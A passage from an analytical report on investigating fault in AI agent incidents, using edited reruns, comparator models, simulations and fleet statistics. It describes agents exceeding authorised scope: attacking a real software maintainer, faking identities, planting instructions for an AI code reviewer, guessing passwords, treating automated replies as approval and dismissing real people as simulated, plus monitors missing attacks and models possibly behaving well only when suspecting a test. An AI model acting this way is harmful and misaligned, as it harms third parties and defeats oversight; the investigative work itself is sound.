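Even if an edit stops the harm, the operator was not necessarily at fault for leaving it out. An obedient model will refrain from almost any act if the latest message forbids it, so by that standard operators would be at fault for every harmful act they had not forbidden. The relevant edits are those a careful operator would have made in advance, without knowing what the model would do.

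Edits that fail to prevent the behavior are more informative about the model. Three copies attacked a person even though their own summary included an instruction not to, and it is hard to find anything the operator left out that would excuse this.

### Tracing Grok's posts to its instructions

In an earlier case, edits to the prompt led Elon Musk's company xAI to blame the instructions it had given its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler from its account on the social network X. On 12 July, xAI publicly traced the posts to a software update that had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt and had been active for 16 hours.

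To find the responsible lines, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It named three lines, which were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the instruction to reflect other posts led Grok to follow extremist users instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

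This explanation is plausible and more specific than anything in the Claude investigations. xAI removed text that had been in the original prompt, while Anthropic and AISI mostly added new text. Removing a line directly tests whether the outcome depended on it.

But xAI published no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed. Removing one line at a time also misses the cause when two lines are each sufficient, because removing either one changes nothing. If the lines work only in combination, removing any of them stops the posts, so each looks like the whole cause. An investigator can test all eight combinations of three lines, but the 16 edits in the AISI experiment have 65,536 combinations.

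xAI also stated that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Ablation cannot establish that without a comparator model, which might have followed all three lines and still refused to praise Hitler. Since xAI was both developer and operator, blaming the prompt kept the fault inside the company, but it moved it from the product that xAI sells to a mistake in an update.

### Realism, graders and the choice of edits

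An edit is only useful if copies treat it as part of the run. They may not have treated the line that stopped Mythos 5 this way, because network software would not normally report that a server is not a replica in a security exercise. A copy might stop because it believes the line, or because such an odd line suggests that somebody is testing its conduct. More natural edits, such as certificate details, did not change the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from certainty that the server was real and how much from the strangeness of the line.

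Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and invented tool results may have led to unrepresentative behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in only 9% of the AISI reruns did Mythos 5 consider in its reasoning whether its tool results were simulated. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out suspicions that the model never wrote down. Investigators could test an edit by showing fresh copies of the model pairs of transcripts, one edited and one not, and asking which one was edited. If the copies do no better than chance, the edit probably fits the rest of the transcript.

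The graders are another source of error. Both teams used language models to classify the results, and the AISI team used Claude Opus 5 both to classify behaviour and to run the simulation. Suppose a grader misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs. If an edit lowers the true attack rate from 60% to 20%, the measured rate will fall from 58% to 26%, which understates the effect but gets its direction right.

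Comparisons between conditions are reliable only if the edit does not change the grader's error rates. Suppose another edit leaves the true attack rate at 60% but changes the model's reasoning so that the attacks sound more innocent, and the grader now misses half of them. The reported rate falls from 58% to 34%, although the model attacks just as often.

Something similar happened with one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see Mythos 5's reasoning, which described the internet as simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Graders of edited reruns should therefore assess the actions separately from the reasoning, and people should check a sample from each condition.

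The investigator's freedom to choose edits may be the most serious problem when the parties are in dispute. If someone tries 20 edits that have no effect and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have one. A developer could keep rewording a warning until it stopped the model, then blame the operator for omitting it. An operator could collect warnings that the model ignored. Both could report their reruns truthfully and still mislead.

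The parties could guard against this by agreeing on the edits beforehand, reporting every one they tried, and repeating any successful edit on fresh copies. Järviniemi and colleagues partly did this by choosing combinations at random and publishing the edited summary with sensitive details removed. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can propose edits it did not try, such as deleting the false statement about internet access, but running them still requires access to the model.

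## Putting other models in the same position

Investigators also give the transcript to other models and see what they do from the same point, because copies of one model cannot show whether that model was at fault. If most of the other models also attack, the situation explains much of the outcome, and if most don't, more of it is due to the original model.

### Choosing the comparator

Comparing a model with its previous version tests whether the developer's latest changes made it worse, but it isn't always clear which model is the previous version. Anthropic scored its models from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with about 2.4 for the earlier Mythos Preview and between 4.5 and 5.9 for seven Sonnet and Opus models. Mythos 5 was therefore worse than Mythos Preview but better than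 the Sonnet and Opus models.

A previous version may also avoid the misbehavior only because it is less capable. A model that cannot work out how to open a PyPI account will not publish a malicious package, even if it would otherwise do so.

Comparing the model with the best one available tests whether a safer model was possible. A safer model counts against the developer only if it could have been built at the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are both newer than Mythos 5, so they may not show that it could have been. A safer model may not count against the operator at all. A company that can choose any model might be at fault for choosing a dangerous one, but AISI was running Mythos 5 to find out what it could do, and could not have learned that from another model.

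Comparing a model with the typical model is a good way to judge what an operator should have expected, but by this standard a model isn't at fault for any failing that most models share.

A careful human professional would provide a standard that does not depend on the state of AI. Anthropic comes close to this standard when it calls Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings negligent, partly because the model planned things like searching for cryptocurrency, which are unlikely to belong in a security exercise. But neither Anthropic nor AISI has published a test of human professionals in the same position. Such a test would be difficult because a person reading the transcript would not have spent the previous 20 hours on the task and would know it was a study.

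Without a measured rate for professionals, an investigator might assume that they never attack, which sets p₀ to 0 and the probability of necessity to 1, whatever the context was. The assumption seems safe for publishing malicious code on a public registry. It is less safe for Opus 4.7's first step, since a human tester who found a reachable website with the target's name might also have looked around it. But a careful tester would probably have asked for a list of permitted systems before starting, which the models couldn't do because they had nobody to ask.

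### Nine Claude models at three decision points

Anthropic ran nine of its models for one turn, starting just before the harmful action in each of the Mythos 5, internal model and Opus 4.7 transcripts (actions 67, 764 and 1,816, respectively). For each incident, the table lists the model that caused it and the approximate share of reruns in which each of four models held back.

| Model | Mythos 5 transcript | Internal model transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
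|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | About 25% | About 48% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | About 25% | Not stated separately |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

On the Mythos 5 transcript, most of the remaining models held back in 53% to 67% of reruns, so Mythos 5 was clearly worse than related models at that point. The ranking on the internal model's transcript was stranger, because two of the older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, held back most often, in about 85% of reruns, while the much newer Opus 5 did no better than the internal model.

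The verdict therefore depends heavily on the comparison model. Applying the Tian-Pearl bounds to these rates gives an estimate of the probability that the choice of model was necessary for the harmful step. With Mythos 5.1 as the comparison model, this probability is at least 0.81 for Mythos 5, about 0.75 for the internal model and at least 0.78 for Opus 4.7, so the model was probably a but-for cause of the step in all three cases. With Opus 5 as the comparison model, the probability is 1 for Mythos 5, between 0.37 and 0.58 for Opus 4.7, and about 0 for the internal model.

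A typical comparator gives a less definite answer. If it held back in 60% of reruns on the Mythos 5 transcript, the probability would be between 0.48 and 0.78. Opus 5 had a perfect score on that transcript but one of the worst scores on the internal model's transcript, so it would be a mistake to call it "the best available model" because of the perfect score. The parties to a dispute should choose their comparator before they see the results.

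All these figures cover a single turn, and a model that holds back for one turn may attack in the next. Anthropic also ran all nine models for up to ten actions from action 1,238, where the internal model had originally stopped. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of reruns, compared with 5.5% for the internal model and under 1% for Mythos 5. The other six models never did. The internal model was among the worst of the nine at action 764 but second best at action 1,238, so even when an investigator compares the same models, the verdict on one run can depend on which decision is tested.

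### Models from two developers under the same edits

Anthropic compared only its own models. Järviniemi and colleagues also included models from OpenAI when they tested the edited compaction summary from the AISI incident. Ten models each resumed the task 225 times, with the runs divided evenly among the levels of editing.

The main comparison covers seven of these models: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. In separate runs, the researchers asked each model directly whether continuing would harm real people. Six of the seven often attacked in circumstances where they said it would. Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test.

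This result makes it harder to attribute the attack to a defect specific to Mythos 5, or even to Anthropic's models. But Mythos 5 was the most consistent attacker. Across all ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack. If Mythos 5 did so in practically all of its runs, the other nine averaged about 36%, which gives the choice of Mythos 5 a probability of necessity of about 0.64. But the average includes runs with summaries edited to be much clearer than the original, so the other models may have attacked more often with the original.

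The finding about what the models said depends on which question they were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether real people would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The gap was slight at most for Mythos 5.1 and the two OpenAI models. The wording therefore affects how many models appear to have acted against their own judgement, though not how often they attacked.

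Even the models that stopped typically didn't undo what had already been done to the maintainer, which included a public post containing a trap. A careful professional who realised the mistake would be expected to remove the post and warn the maintainer.

The researchers also told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models said in most runs that the maintainer was real. This weakens the defence that the evidence would have misled any model. But a simulator invented the results of the models' inquiries, so it is hard to know what a reasonable investigator would have concluded from them.

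### Inheriting another model's actions

A comparator that starts partway through a transcript inherits decisions it might never have made. At action 67, Sonnet 5 is given a record in which it has apparently already left the test environment and started looking for ways to attack. If it goes ahead, that may be weak evidence of what it would have done had it started the task from the beginning.

Suppose the original model reaches a certain decision point in 20% of runs and attacks from there 75% of the time, while the comparator reaches it in 4% of runs and attacks 50% of the time. In reruns from that point, the comparator attacks two thirds as often as the original. Over the whole task, the original attacks by this route in 15% of runs and the comparator in 2%. The probability that the choice of model was necessary for the attack is at least 0.33 by the first comparison and at least 0.87 by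 the second.

Anthropic similarly warns that its own reruns may not reliably show how likely Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would be to attack, because the context was filled with another model's actions and each model took only one turn. It says a proper assessment would let the models work from scratch in a similar environment, as Anthropic did in separate simulations.

The choice of cut points creates a bias in the other direction. Investigators cut the transcript where the original model went wrong, which selects a moment when that model is likely to do badly. A comparison model will look better even if it has equally serious weaknesses in other situations. Anthropic's results fit this pattern, since each original model was the worst, or tied for worst, on its own transcript. Mythos 5 held back less often than the internal model on the Mythos 5 transcript, but more often on the internal model's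 transcript (38% against almost none). An investigator with only one of these transcripts would have ranked the two models differently depending on which one it was.

Testing each model on the other's transcript exposes this bias but does not remove the inherited actions. The original AISI tests allow a comparison without them, because every model began the task itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. According to XenoSpectrum, 10 of the 122 runs across all seven models included such actions. The tenth was therefore one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models had none in their combined 44 runs.

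The probability that choosing Mythos 5 was necessary for an unsanctioned action is at least 0.86, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparator. But the counts are small, and the models may not have received the same mix of tasks and faulty prompts. The comparison also covers unsanctioned actions of any kind, not just the attack on the maintainer.

### Two branches of one model

Models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot identify which of the developer's choices made the difference. A better way to test one choice is to train two versions from the same starting point and change only that choice. This test is also closer to the legal question of whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

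Anthropic could run such a test because it had released Mythos 5 without the boundary exercises, which it calls alignment environments. In one kind, an ordinary task becomes impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This is directly relevant to the incidents because several of the models did harm after failing to complete their task by permitted means.

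Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a branch trained on more of these environments. Both came from the same checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Anthropic gave the checkpoint and both later models the biased-reasoning test, which uses 12 scenarios.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
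|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The extra environments probably helped, since the branch trained with them scored 1.3 points better than the released model. But the checkpoint both branches started from scored worse than either, so the biased reasoning existed before they split. Leaving out the environments did not create it, though it may have left more of it in place.

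Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause of the problem. Mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, so training did not seem to be rewarding it. Anthropic also examined computer-use tasks in which models sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds, correctly, that the website was simulated. The rate of these excuses fell from 0.65% to 0.14% over Mythos 5's training. Opus 5 finished higher, at 0.21%, yet scored much better on the biased-reasoning test, so these excuses cannot by themselves explain the difference between the two models.

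The developer can be at fault even if no root cause is known. Similarly, a factory that skips a safety check can be at fault for shipping a defective part even if nobody knows how the defect arose. Anthropic attributes its mistake in removing the environments to imperfect information. When it removed them, it had only early versions of a few of them, little evidence that they worked, and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The model version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the day, but the drop was within the usual variation between training runs. These facts make the decision easier to defend because they concern what Anthropic knew at the time.

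Anthropic also does not specify whether the branch in the table is the early version that it could have released but rejected, or one that it trained afterwards, and it has since expanded its set of environments. If the branch used environments that did not exist when Anthropic chose which version to release, its score shows what was possible later. Of the two candidates for release, only the chosen one had been trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. That penalty might make a model less inclined to ask whether a target is in scope, so even a direct comparison of the candidates would not isolate the effect of the environments.

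A lower score for biased reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of publishing a malicious package. To measure that chance, Anthropic would need to run the rejected version on the incident transcript from action 67, and again on a simulated copy of the whole task.

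## Rebuilding the incident in simulation

Reruns from partway through a transcript can't show how often a model would get into trouble in the first place, or whether a different opening instruction would have prevented that. To find out, investigators have to rerun the task from the beginning and simulate everything the model could access.

### How a full simulation works

Anthropic and AISI both used versions of Petri, an auditing program in which a second language model, the auditor, simulates everything the tested model interacts with. The auditor starts from a written description of the scenario. If the tested model scans a network, the auditor writes the results, and if the tested model contacts a software maintainer, the auditor writes the reply. No real commands are run. Another model then grades the transcript.

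A rerun needs invented tool results only at the end of a real transcript, but in a full simulation the auditor has to keep a whole world consistent, for up to 200 turns in AISI's version. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how the AISI team tried to make this world more convincing. The team gave the auditor small tools for things it got wrong, such as hashes, which a language model can't reliably calculate unaided. They also told it to watch for moments when the tested model noticed a mistake, and to go back and write a better tool result.

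The auditor can go back to an earlier point to repair the simulation or to try a different approach. Going back complicates the statistics, because a model that attacks in 10% of attempts will attack at least once in five attempts 41% of the time. Souly and colleagues report that the auditor went back only occasionally.

Anthropic let the models work from scratch, whereas AISI started most of its runs with an invented compaction summary, in which the model had already spent many hours on the task and failed. One published example lists about twenty failed approaches. Unlike the transcript of the real incident, these summaries contain no attack already under way, so the model has to think of one itself. But the model still starts with a history it didn't produce, and the failures in it may push the model towards desperate measures. In separate scenarios without such summaries, GPT-6 Astra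 still took unsanctioned actions, though Souly and colleagues warn against comparing the rates.

### Mythos 5 against other models

Anthropic built capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. It counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful act by a model, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

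AISI used 100 scenarios, each with a security challenge and a target that the instructions described as in scope. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through them, two to five times per scenario for the main results. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. This was the last of five stages, the first of which was investigating that party.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful act | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
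|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | Not tested |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 has by far the worst results in both columns. This is better evidence against the model than its poor results on its own transcript, because nobody chose these scenarios by looking for the moment when Mythos 5 went wrong. Mythos 5 also repeatedly arrived at similar attacks from new starting points, which shows that the real attacks were not freak events.

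The absolute rates are much less trustworthy. Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of Anthropic's runs, but tried to deliver malicious code in only one of AISI's 300 runs. The probability that using Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5 would have prevented the harm is between 0.62 and 0.84 on Anthropic's figures and at least 0.98 on AISI's.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, which Anthropic would have counted as severe harm, but went on to try to deliver malicious code in only 8%. The auditor also affects the rates. Anthropic says that its auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give. *Audit Tools of the Trade* (2026) compares auditors that have no reference material with auditors that have transcripts or a real codebase, and finds that the context an auditor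 is given can affect what it elicits. Two investigators could therefore simulate the same incident with the same auditor model and get different rates because they gave it different files.

A model can also score low for reasons other than restraint. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and the two newer OpenAI models held back in AISI's scenarios, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore reflect a lack of skill. Opus 4.8's score has a different explanation, because in 153 of 200 runs its reasoning filled its context before the run ended.

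Mythos 5 was not the worst in every kind of simulation. When Anthropic tested whether models would try to break out of a closed environment during ordinary technical work, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat at its tasks did so in 38% of runs. So investigators who conclude that a model has a dangerous disposition need to say in what kind of situation it shows up.

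### Testing the operator's instructions

Full simulation can also test the opening instructions, which stay the same in reruns that start late in a transcript. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the task given to GPT-6 Astra: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They used the ten scenarios that had most often led the model to misbehave in early testing. The model reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 runs with it. For a run that reached that stage without the sentence, the probability that including it would have prevented the attack is at least 0.84.

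This counts heavily against an operator who leaves out such a sentence, because any careful operator could write it without foreseeing the particular attack. It doesn't excuse the developer, since four runs went ahead anyway and the original instructions had already listed the permitted networks. It also doesn't show what effect the sentence would have had in the AISI incident, where the attacker was Mythos 5.

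Fault is harder to apportion for GPT-6 Astra's requests for permission. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the user to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that message as approval, sometimes after remarking that no human had written it. AISI also uses this message in its ordinary tests. An operator who sets up an agent to receive "please proceed" in reply to every question has made a mistake, whether or not the model is also at fault for treating that reply as approval.

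### When the model is right that the world is fake

Mythos 5 wrongly said the internet was simulated in the real incidents, but the same statement is true in the reconstruction. Anthropic says it can't eliminate this confound, and that concluding the world is simulated seems to make models more willing to do harm.

In 76% of the paper's runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm in a run where it described both as real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after saying that their environment was a simulation.

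Suppose two models each conclude that the world is fake in 90% of simulated runs, and attack in 80% of those. Both therefore attack in 72% of simulated runs. On the real internet, the first model looks at the evidence and wrongly concludes that the world is fake in only 2% of runs, so it attacks in 1.6%. The second makes that mistake in 60% of runs and attacks in 48%. The simulated runs don't reveal this difference, because the world in them really is fake, so neither model can make that mistake.

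For Mythos 5, the real transcripts supply much of the missing information, because it made the mistake on the real internet in tests by two separate organisations. The confound is more serious for models such as GPT-6 Astra, where the case depends on simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis of the incident transcript because it noticed the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Across the 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models.

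Even so, a model's remarks about simulation may be an excuse for the attack rather than the reason for it. GPT-6 Astra sometimes found real errors in the simulation, but it also invented some. It once called a hash synthetic because it miscounted the hash's 64 characters as 63. Souly and colleagues saw it describe the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another. They also saw it attack targets it had called probably real. They add that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the world was real. That is a fair point about obedience, but it is weaker evidence of willingness to hurt anyone.

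Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found this belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where models were doing real work. Anthropic suggests that models might make this mistake because much of their training takes place in simulated environments, so they may lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, the mistake is partly a result of the developer's training, and is a weak defence for the developer.

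### Why the newer models behave better

Anthropic's newer models did less harm than Mythos 5 in both simulations. If this is because they are better trained, then a safer model was possible, though perhaps not at the time. But the result is very weak evidence of what they would have done in Mythos 5's place if they behaved well because they suspected their conduct was being tested.

Anthropic hypothesises that better training environments reduced biased reasoning, and supports this with the comparison of two branches of Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues don't reject that explanation, but say that they can't confidently distinguish it from the other one. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, which slightly overstates the difference between the published reports.

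A model can notice that it is in a simulation without suspecting that its conduct is being tested. Hacking exercises are normally simulated, so the model may still think that its only job is to find the flag. That belief may encourage it to attack, which would make the rate of attacks in simulation too high. A model that thinks somebody is examining its ethics has a reason to behave, which would make the rate too low.

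Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs. More recent Anthropic models did so far more often, so AISI hesitates to credit their training for their better behavior. Anthropic found, however, that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. They therefore didn't behave better only because they believed the simulation was real. A model that recognizes a simulation and then behaves well could be well trained, but it could also have guessed what the test was for.

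In AISI's two experiments, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack when they resumed the edited transcript of the real incident, but almost never tried to deliver malicious code in the invented scenarios. The real transcript may have been more convincing and aroused less suspicion, or the models may have carried on with the attack because it was already under way.

An investigator could separate these explanations by starting from a real transcript at a point before any misconduct. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests this general approach, in which an auditor takes over a real session partway through. The continuations stayed about as realistic as the sessions they came from, and in 900 of them no model said outright that it was being evaluated. For the AISI incident, the replay would naturally start just before Mythos 5 first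 looked for an outside target. If Opus 5 still held back there, the case that better training explains the difference would be much stronger.

### What car crash investigators can do

Road crash investigators have used reconstruction for much longer, and they can rely on physics. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface, all of which engineers can measure on a test track. The car's sensors record where everything was. The disputes are about what a human driver would have done, which is harder to establish.

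On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for the human driver came from a computer model of someone who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. Waymo's researchers had fitted the model's reaction times to human responses in recorded traffic conflicts and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, but the company did not publish its calculation for this crash when it announced the estimate.

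The claim depends on letting the imaginary human approach at the same speed as the Waymo car. A driver who approached at 11 miles per hour and reacted just as slowly would have had at least as much braking distance as the one who slowed from 17 to 14, and would have hit the child at about 5 miles per hour or less. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's simulation could be perfectly accurate about braking and still not answer that question. A rerun from just before an agent's harmful act has the same limitation.

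The crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a better example of what investigators can establish from physical records. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise, reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data and video. It found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved when it should have stayed still.

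Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have realised that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking. This is a judgement about people, but few would dispute it. The engineer Philip Koopman later drew on the published findings to argue that an automated car should respond even earlier, when it recognises a collision happening right beside it. As with Waymo, the argument was more about when a careful driver would have begun to react than about how the cars moved.

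An agent simulation relies on imagined human behavior and has no physical laws to constrain the rest. No equation predicts what a stranger will reply to a message or how a registry will treat a new account, so the auditor has to guess. The guess may be plausible, but somebody has to check it against the real world.

### How to validate an agent simulator

The basic test is to run the same model on the same task in the real environment and in the simulator, then compare the rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI has done this for ordinary chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next answer, and measured how often it showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they compared these predicted rates with the rates in real use.

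Across three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The correlation is less impressive because, for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall. Simulation was usually better for the behaviours that had changed most.

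The study's search for the source of the errors is its most useful part for incident investigators. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the simulated surroundings differed from reality, and the largest errors remained. With perfect surroundings, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The study tested single answers in a chat, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions depends on its surroundings far more.

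AISI has some of the data for a similar check. Anthropic's count for Mythos 5 was 9 of 43 real runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. An accurate simulation of the same task, with the same faulty prompts, should give a rate in that range. It should also leave the model's other 34 runs uneventful. A simulator that turned every run into an attack would reproduce the incident but be useless for assigning fault, because it would make any instruction or model look dangerous.

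The same applies to the other models. UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Five models took none in their combined 44 runs, so a valid simulator should give them an average rate below about 7%. AISI's 100 scenarios can't serve as this test because they are new challenges designed to elicit attacks. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in them about nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the real tests the share of its runs with unsanctioned actions was about seven times as large. This suggests that simulations may roughly reproduce the ratio between models even when the rates are wrong, but the real ratio depends on a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol.

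Matching the overall rate isn't enough, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a simulator might make the world too easy to recognise as fake and also make accounts too hard to open. Investigators can also check individual tool results. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with the real ones on 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. Including failures matters because a simple simulator tends to return a generic error message where the real server gives a specific one. *MCP-Persona* also gives both versions the same starting data, so that the simulator doesn't fail just because it has no record of a particular user.

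Another check is whether a detector can distinguish simulated tool results from genuine ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives a language model a roughly even mix of the two and asks how likely each result is to be simulated. If the detector does no better than chance, the tested model probably can't distinguish them either, though a stronger model might be able to.

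Finally, the simulator should predict the effect of a change. Investigators could test this by running a harmless task on real machines in a sealed network, with and without an added instruction, and checking whether the simulator shows the same effect. They should finalize the simulator's settings before comparing it with the held-out incidents, since with enough adjustments designers can make any simulator reproduce an outcome they already know. They should also take care in choosing the auditor, the model that simulates the environment. AISI used Opus 5 as the auditor for every model, including Opus 5 itself and its competitors from OpenAI, and in a dispute between developers the losing side would want to see the results with a different auditor.

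## Statistics from the whole fleet of copies

A simulator may give the wrong rate of harm, so investigators can also look at real runs. All the copies of a model in use form its fleet, and they leave records of what they did with real websites and real people. Investigators can search these records to find how often other copies did the same thing in comparable situations, and under whose configuration. But nobody assigned these copies their contexts at random, as an investigator can in an edited rerun, so a difference between two groups of runs may have a cause the investigator has not thought of.

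### Ten harmful runs out of 122

The tests that led to the AISI incident are a good example because the institute has published both the total number of runs and the number that went wrong. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs on two simulated networks, and its count for Mythos 5 matches Anthropic's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
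|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All models except Mythos 5 | 79 | 1 | 1% | 0.2–7% |

If the ten harmful runs had fallen at random among the 122, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them about once in 3,000 times. Most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued came from one copy's sustained effort, so runs are a better unit to count than actions.

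All seven models had open internet access and no filters, so these conditions cannot by themselves explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than the others. The gap is strong evidence against the model, and it does not depend on anything an auditor invented.

However, the comparison does not clear AISI of fault. Internet access was open in all 122 runs, so the data cannot show how much it contributed. If AISI had closed the network, every model, including Mythos 5, would have had a count of zero.

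It also does not rule out an effect from the faulty prompts, which were used in ten of Mythos 5's runs, according to XenoSpectrum. These are not the same ten as the runs with unsanctioned actions. The size of the effect depends on how many of Mythos 5's nine harmful runs had a faulty prompt. If seven did, the rate of harmful runs was 70% with the faulty prompt and 6% without it. If two did, the rate was about 20% either way. AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts do not explain all of the misbehavior.

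The faulty prompts could also distort the comparison between models. Suppose seven of Mythos 5's nine harmful runs had the faulty prompt and no other model received it. Without the runs that had that prompt, Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in 2 of 33 runs and the other models in 1 of 79. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. A breakdown of the runs by model and prompt would show whether the faulty prompts explain the difference.

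As with reruns, the rate also depends on what counts as the same act. The campaign against the software maintainer happened in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 2%. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the other eight harmful runs the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for an AI code reviewer. The 2% rate is compatible with the 100% rate in AISI's reruns because it covers the whole task from the beginning, while the reruns started with the attack already under way.

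### Finding the right denominator

Anthropic had a much harder time working out how many runs to count. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. But it had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. It discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January 2026.

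Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

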